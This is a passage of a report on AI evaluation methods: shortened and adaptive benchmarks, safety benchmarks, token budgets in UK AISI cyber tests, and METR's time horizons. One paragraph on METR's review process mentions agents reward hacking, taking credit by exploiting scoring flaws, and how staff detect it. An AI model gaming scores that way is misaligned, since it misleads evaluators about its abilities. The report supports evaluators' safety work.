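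Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the formula to 102 models and then tested partly trained versions of six others. On MMLU, with a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, their method gave steadier scores that better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark. Across six benchmarks, scores from 50 adaptively chosen questions predicted such ranks slightly better than scores from 500 random ones. The test can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. On one benchmark, this took about 20 questions early in a model's training and over 80 midway through.

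*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that 41 questions were enough to estimate a model's ability on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 5,600 questions in the paper's collection. Ranking more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places.

Adaptive tests take longer because each question can only be chosen after the previous answer is in. The delay matters little for multiple-choice questions but is serious for agents. Twenty tasks of eight hours each take eight hours on parallel machines, but almost a week one after another. Ling and colleagues add that each model gets different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

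Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Most of these contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, so "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. WMDP instead contains questions about dangerous biology, and a wrong answer counts as safe. They aimed for a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

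| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

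The adaptive test used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts on the five benchmarks where it reached the target. Random sampling, which needs no theory, would have achieved much of this reduction, because these benchmarks are far longer than they need to be for ranking models. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts, less than 1% of the benchmark, gave a correlation of 0.93.

### Agent benchmarks shrink less

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and each result is noisy. Ndzomga tested a simple rule on seven of HAL's benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. It is based on the information formula, where P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5.

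Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ndzomga reports 44% to 70% fewer tasks, or a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. For a typical agent, the method would save about $450 across six of HAL's benchmarks, assuming that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks. The evaluator first needs full results from at least five to ten agents to learn which tasks are of middling difficulty. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks were of middling difficulty, too few for a usable test.

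The shorter tests preserved the ranking of agents well, with an average correlation of about 0.95 when Ndzomga predicted one agent's place from the others. Predictions of the scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when only one agent was new, but 0.65 when the scaffold was new, and it fell below zero on Online Mind2Web.

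The filter works mainly because it excludes the hardest tasks, which Ndzomga regards as noise. A test of only the hardest tasks ranked agents badly because nearly all agents failed every task. For a risk evaluator, though, the first success on a task that every earlier agent had failed may be the most important result of the test. Ndzomga says the filter is inappropriate for claims about absolute capability.

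### Models unlike the earlier ones

All these methods except simple random sampling rely on past models to decide which questions to ask or how to interpret the answers. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, checked what happens when a new model differs from those past models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. In one experiment, they drew the new models at random from the same pool as the old ones. In the other, they fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

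| Method | Questions | Average error for similar models | Average error for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 50 | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random questions with a regression fitted to earlier models | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| gp-IRT, the method in tinyBenchmarks | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected prediction (AIPW) | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of random questions | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

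The regression was among the best methods for similar models and among the worst for stronger ones. More questions barely reduced its error for stronger models, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the error of a plain random average fell to 2.0. Most of the regression's error is therefore bias. Zhang and colleagues don't report the direction of this error, but it probably makes strong models look weaker than they are, because the regression was fitted only to low scores.

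Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem with adaptive tests. If no earlier model could answer certain questions, the formula gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches those questions, and the test can no longer rank them by difficulty.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is a partial fix. The tester predicts the new model's answers to every question, then uses the predictions to correct for a random sample that happens to be too easy or too hard. Suppose the model gets 60% of its 50 sampled questions right, and the predicted scores were 62% for those questions and 57% for the rest. The sample seems to have been about 5 points too easy, so the estimate becomes 55%. Errors in the predictions cancel on average, because they affect sampled and unsampled questions equally. The method beat plain random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for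 stronger models, though by only about 13% on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every method they tried. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 questions gave 4.0. They don't support it for similar models, where the best method's error was 2.7 points and random sampling's was 3.3. An evaluator testing a new and unusually capable model should therefore spend the money on more random questions.

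### Ranking and absolute risk

Most of the large savings in this field come from studies that judge a short test by whether it ranks models correctly. But a decision about releasing a model usually depends on what it can do or how often it behaves dangerously, and a correct ranking does not establish either.

Even a random subset of a benchmark can rank models correctly but get their scores wrong. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) traces part of the instability of random sampling to a shift in all models' scores together, which occurs when the chosen questions happen to be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose three models would comply with 2%, 4% and 8% of the harmful requests in a full benchmark. A subset with half the usual share of hard-to-refuse requests might give 1%, 2% and 4%. The ranking is unchanged, but a company that refuses to release any model above 5% would now release the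 third one.

Selecting questions for how well they rank models makes the problem systematic. When building fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded prompts on which the models' behaviour hardly varied. With at most 82 models per benchmark, their cut-off removes exactly the prompts on which all the models behaved alike. Every model may have refused such a prompt, or every model may have given dangerous help. Neither result helps to rank the models, but people responsible for safety would want to know about the second. A new model could also be the first to give dangerous help on a prompt that all earlier models refused.

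Adaptive selection avoids such questions too, because their discrimination is low. Hofmann and colleagues found that it almost eliminated questions with wrong answer keys. But the formula would barely distinguish a misprinted question from one that reveals a rare hazard present in strong and weak models alike.

Short tests also cover fewer kinds of harm. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, so a six-prompt test misses at least 308. Choosing prompts at random can also miss rare, severe behaviour. If five prompts in a set of 1,000 bring it out, a random 100 will contain none of them 59% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced every answer to safe or unsafe, so a mildly improper reply counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. A good overall estimate can also hide large errors. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that if a subset overstates some abilities and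 understates others, the errors can cancel and leave the total looking nearly perfect.

Ndzomga replies that full benchmarks do not measure absolute ability either, because their tasks are chosen for convenience, many have faulty grading, and scores depend on the scaffold. Running every task reproduces those faults at greater expense, whereas a ranking does not change if a distortion stretches or shifts all the scores together. This is a good argument against treating 4% on a benchmark as the chance of harm in real use. A ranking can even be informative about risk if a new model ranks below an older one on dangerous abilities and the older one has a long record of use without serious harm. But no such comparison is available for a model that ranks above all earlier ones, and the reply does not address the hazards that a short test leaves out.

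It is better to shorten only part of the test. Suppose experts mark 50 of 1,000 prompts as severe. The evaluator runs all 50 and a random 100 of the other 950, which is 85% fewer prompts than the full test. If the model fails one severe prompt and four of the random ones, the estimated failure rate for the full set is (1 + 0.04 × 950)/1,000, or 3.9%, and the evaluator knows about the severe failure. Because the sample is random, the estimate does not depend on the new model resembling old ones. Ndzomga similarly recommends running the full benchmark after a major jump in capability.

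This approach requires experts to judge severity in advance, and it saves less when testing agents. The tasks that best represent a serious attack or a long stretch of independent research tend to be the longest, so the tasks that evaluators should not cut may account for most of the cost.

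## Stopping an agent too early: the UK AI Security Institute's token budgets

An evaluator who keeps every task in a benchmark can still save money by ending each run early. Tests of agents usually limit the tokens, steps, hours or dollars that an agent may use on a task, and an agent that reaches the limit before succeeding fails. The limit stops a stuck agent from spending more and gives every model the same allowance. For example, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, limits each run to 10 hours and 5 million tokens. It weights tokens roughly by price, so an output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and a repeated input token counts a tenth as much as a new one.

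Such caps used to have little effect on test results. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that most of the models it tested stopped improving well before they reached their token limits. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models achieved the vast majority of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens. A much larger budget made a negligible difference for one of them on Cybench, a set of security exercises.

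But the same limit can affect some models more than others. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did. GLM's score therefore depends on its speed as well as its ability.

### From one score to a curve

When an agent fails under a cap, it may be unable to do the task, or it may simply need longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separate these cases by giving agents a large budget and recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the score at any smaller budget t is then

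S(t) = runs that succeed within t tokens ÷ all runs

Suppose an agent makes five runs. Four succeed, after 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The agent's score is 40% with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. The 40% is accurate for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do with a larger one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, calls the plot of S(t) a capability curve.

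An evaluator can get the whole curve from one set of long runs, without running a separate test at each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used this method, applying lower budgets to finished runs. The method is less reliable when agents can see how much of their budget is left, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, because an agent with a small budget might pace itself differently.

The curve can never fall, because a run that submits one correct answer keeps the credit for it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The curve therefore shows what someone could get from the model if they can recognise a correct answer.

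### Fifty million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports the institute's first study of budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular each used some of their private cyber tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators normally set.

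Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

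The runs cost AISI about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government body can easily afford. The study had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the model rather than the scaffold.

The scaffold matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, as in the earlier example of input costs, an agent uses 2.5 million tokens in 70 steps. After 200 steps and about 20 million tokens, the history fills a 200,000-token window and the run has to stop, even if budget remains. AISI therefore used compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its history with a summary. If the summary is short and the agent writes a new one whenever the history reaches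 130,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens lasts about 760 steps.

Training may also explain why newer models benefit more. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 could not benefit from more computing power per task than they had used in training. Tillman believes companies learned to get past that limit only within the last year or so, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies do not publish how much computing power they use per task in training.

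### Which benchmarks respond

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends beyond cyber tasks. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five other benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but an automated judge ended an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

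The table compares the large budgets with the highest budget that evaluators typically use for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
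| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain amounts to between one and two extra problems out of 12. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because some evaluators already allow 7 or 16 million tokens on them, and most of the improvement comes before that point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the project, reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who still stops at 1 million would miss that improvement.

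On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes this to extra computing helping most where agents can check their own work. A coding agent can test its code by running it, but a model giving medical advice has no comparable check. However, at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so hardly any used the full 10 million tokens. The flat curve shows that these models ran out of new answers in this scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues accept that a different scaffold might do better and that the automated judge may have contributed to the plateau.

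Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the software told the agent whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. The larger figure overstates the model's expert knowledge, because a person working on an open question has nobody to mark their guesses. Such feedback is more realistic for programming or formal proofs, where a computer can check each attempt. Agents in the cyber tests were also told when they had succeeded.

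Other results are mixed. *Beyond Success Rate* found that scores on Cybench rose with spending, while on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score for less money than some lower-scoring runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents that use more tokens are not more successful. But agents also use more tokens on problems they find difficult, so this finding doesn't show what would have happened if an evaluator had let an unfinished run continue.

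The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reconciles the older results with the newer ones in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It found that performance levels off at some budget for the models of every period, but that this budget keeps growing. A cap that was generous for one generation of models can therefore be too low for the next.

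### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million. A single long run gives the agent time to get further into the task and correct mistakes. Separate runs give it ten fresh starts, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long run, using each benchmark's full budget. Ten short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. Scores rose by only 6 points on Terminal-Bench, and by 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. For the three newest models on FrontierMath, ten short runs did worse than one long one.

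Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why restarts are a poor substitute for a long run. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If successes cluster around 30 million tokens, ten runs of 3 million will probably all fail. The smooth curve for a whole benchmark comes from averaging many tasks that take agents different numbers of tokens to solve.

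### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people take. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, whose time horizons rely on the same kind of human timings. For each task, AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

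The constant c depends on the agents and the type of task. AISI puts the exponent α between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task:

| Skilled human time | Tokens needed if α = 0.7 | Tokens needed if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4 million | 0.25 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
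| 8 hours | 4.3 million | 8 million |
| 20 hours | 8.1 million | 20 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million |

A cap of 2.5 million tokens is more than enough for the two shorter tasks but makes the other three impossible, however able the agent is. The longest exercise in AISI's collection would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

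Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it in only two fields. The plot also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may make long tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task billions, which implies faster growth than its exponents do. A working week is about 40 hours, so even with an exponent of 1, if an hour-long task took 2 million tokens, a week-long task would take only 80 million.

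Token caps affect long tasks most, so they distort time horizons more than ordinary scores. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. A budget 20 times as large therefore made the time horizons six or seven times as long. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the power law would predict time horizons at least 20 times as long, so they must also be failing for other reasons.

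The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be progressing. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the most recent year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the time horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

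Newer models gain more from a large token budget mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, although they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator who compares a new model with an old one under a small budget will therefore tend to underestimate the difference, which weakens any argument that the new model is safe because it is only slightly more capable.

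### Testing beyond what people spend today

The usual reason to spend more on a test than most users would is that the same abilities soon become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to an agent's attempts at a dangerous task, a $10,000 attempt would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

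The cost falls fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that it fell by 66% a quarter at first, which would cut the cost of the $10,000 attempt to about $130 if that rate lasted a full year. After two years it was falling by 32% a quarter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would bring the same attempt to between $1,000 and $2,000 after one year. It also found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising, because they are larger and reason for longer.

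None of these rates comes from long attempts at dangerous tasks. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the 13-fold figure, used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Costs may fall more slowly for work that takes an agent hundreds of steps, but even a 5-fold fall each year would cut a $10,000 cost to $400 in two years.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) concludes that evaluators should pay for expensive tests now. Cottier thinks that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but that without it people may not foresee abilities that will soon be widely available.

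A company could object that it has to decide about the model it is releasing today, and that few attackers would spend $10,000 on one attempt. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs $100,000. States and large criminal groups could pay that, but they can also hire skilled people, so the model adds less to their abilities. By next year, when an attempt costs less, attackers will probably also be using a different model. In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later.

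This objection is reasonable for very expensive attempts, but AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Even a billion tokens would cost at most about $1,200 at the same prices. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, in tests on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs.

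For larger sums, the evaluator can report both what the model can do at a price many people could pay and what it can do at a price only a few could pay. The first result matters most for the present release. The second is an early warning of what later models may do cheaply. It also matters for the present release if the company publishes the model's weights, because the company cannot take them back.

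Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets:

| Cost per attempt | Successes out of 20 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $8 | 5 | $32 |
| $25 | 7 | $71 |

AISI suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, to measure ability without overspending. This works well for estimating what an economical attacker would pay, but it is a poor way to find the limit of a model's abilities, because in this example an evaluator who stopped at $8 would miss two of the seven successes.

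### How large a budget is enough

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets the model solve new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple check of this kind on scores:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

AISI treats a model as having plateaued if its success rate rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even this budget gave only a lower bound on what they can do. The standard for a plateau is very strict, though, because each model made 355 runs, and two more successes in the last doubling of the budget are enough to put it above 1.

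Forecasting scores may take less time than running every test until its score levels off. In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours each. Progress on single tasks was irregular, but the average score followed a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) used scores after 2 and 4 hours, together with results from similar tasks, to predict scores after 12 hours. The median error was about 11% of the true score, so the prediction for a true score of 50% would typically be about 45% or 55%. Running tests for 4 hours instead of 12 would save two thirds of the time. But the error figure includes only cases in which the agent had scored something, and the most worrying false negative is a task on which the agent scores nothing until late in the run.

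Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. The full test took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. They also found that it is hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve. Short runs can show that a model is generally stronger than the last one, but an evaluator who wants to know whether it can do a particular dangerous task still needs the long run.

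Some evaluators have begun to change their practice. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and has released optstop, a free tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable (AISI, *Optimal stopping*). A METR (2026) note on how to measure ability treats it as a relationship between score and spending, and cites AISI's curves. In March 2026, AISI wrote that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, steps and time but that the practice was not yet consistent.

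At a machine learning conference in 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that companies' safety policies also take account of the large amounts of computing that people could realistically use. Many of these policies list abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but such a threshold is ambiguous if the policy doesn't state a computing budget. If the threshold were cyber tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, AISI's estimates would put the best models well below it with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million.

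## When the yardstick is human working time: METR's time horizons

Small token budgets distort time horizons, which also depend on how long the same tasks take people. METR, which introduced the measure in 2025, pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. Its chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known measures of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development. As agents improve, METR needs longer tasks, which cost more to time because people must be paid for more hours.

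### Timing people

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions and a program that checks the result. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as professionals who average about five years of relevant experience and mostly attended leading universities. METR asks them to work as quickly as they can.

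People usually make about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 6, the task's human time is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and relied mainly on expert estimates for those tasks.

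The times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, because the contractors start with no knowledge of the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but their speed doesn't affect the calculation.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

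P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β × log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time in minutes, α (alpha) rises with the agent's ability, and β (beta) determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula works like the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of success when α = β × log₂ t, so its 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

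Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long:

| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% time horizon of about 1.2 minutes. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one, which would interest anyone who wants to rely on an agent. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all so short that they would be hard to design and hard to time people on. Estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 tasks of roughly the right length, more than six times the number METR has across all lengths. A few tasks with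 faulty scoring would also ruin the result, since one broken task in a hundred is enough to produce a 1% failure rate.

Even the 80% figure depends partly on how a model performs on very long tasks. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the range separately. If a new model solves some very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% time horizon can then fall even though the model has improved.

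A 50% success rate also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. When METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent. METR therefore learns fairly little from extra runs on the same task.

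### One to two weeks per model

Measuring a model starts with getting access to it, which for an unreleased model includes setting up security controls and fixing problems with unfamiliar software. Staff then work on eliciting the model's abilities on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and correct failures unrelated to those abilities. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, though six runs on every task in its current suite would come to 1,368.

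In theory the runs take about a day, but staff have to restart some of them when the software breaks or a task needs repair. They also check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Automated judges and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide which scores to change. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is a long time when a company is about to release a model.

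METR doesn't have the staff to measure a time horizon for every model. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It prioritizes models whose results would inform an assessment of risks from autonomous AI.

Changing the task suite adds work because old results are no longer comparable with new ones. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had never been near the frontier.

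### Running out of long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR tried to catch up with the models by revising the task set in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

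The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.8 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 21 hours, to 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the human times for the other 26 (84%) are estimates. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite depend on estimates, the share among the shorter tasks is only about 20%. The evidence about human times is therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

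Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote this two days after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

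METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws tasks and runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, fits the curve again, and does this many times. If a model fails plenty of long tasks, every draw contains enough failures to show where the curve crosses 50%. But Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The interval extends so far upwards because some draws leave out most of the model's failures, which puts the crossing point far beyond any task in the suite.

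The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At the rates of progress in *Time Horizon 1.1*, time horizons take 11 to 16 months to grow that much. By this measurement, then, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from roughly level with its predecessor to about a year ahead of it.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe Mythos as the last point on the chart.

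### What longer tasks would cost

METR knew from the start that it had few tasks. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the original time horizon paper, explained in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that good tasks are very expensive to create, so the team made only as many as it needed for acceptable error bars. He mentioned that more than $150,000 had been spent by that point.

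Human baselines for longer tasks would cost much more. The table assumes pay of $50 an hour, which is low for experienced security engineers, and four successful attempts per task:

| Human time | One attempt | Four attempts | Thirty tasks of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $12.50 | $50 | $1,500 |
| 2 hours | $100 | $400 | $12,000 |
| 16 hours | $800 | $3,200 | $96,000 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | $32,000 | $960,000 |

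The last row represents 19,200 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time employee. That total excludes writing the tasks and any failed attempts, which METR has to pay for but cannot use in its average. If half the attempts failed after the full 160 hours, the bill would be about $1.9 million.

Six agent runs on a 160-hour task would cost less than $1,200, compared with $32,000 for the four human attempts. This estimate assumes that an agent needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task and that the AI Security Institute's power law holds for much longer tasks. Each 160-hour run would then need at most 160 million tokens, which would cost less than $200 at the institute's prices. METR can reuse the human times for every later model until the task becomes too easy for agents.

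The same problem affects other difficult benchmarks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. It argues that new benchmarks will keep getting more expensive as models improve, partly because of the human baselines.

Even with enough money, it would be hard to measure accurately how long people need for the longest tasks. A 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and few skilled engineers can leave their jobs for a month to do an exercise. Those who can may not be typical. People who are making slow progress are also more likely to give up on a month-long task than on an afternoon's work. Since METR averages only the successful times, this would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

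Cotra raises a more basic difficulty. METR wants tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces, and there may not be many of these that take a month. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month of software work is much easier to divide, and a team would often do better by writing a plan and sharing out the parts.

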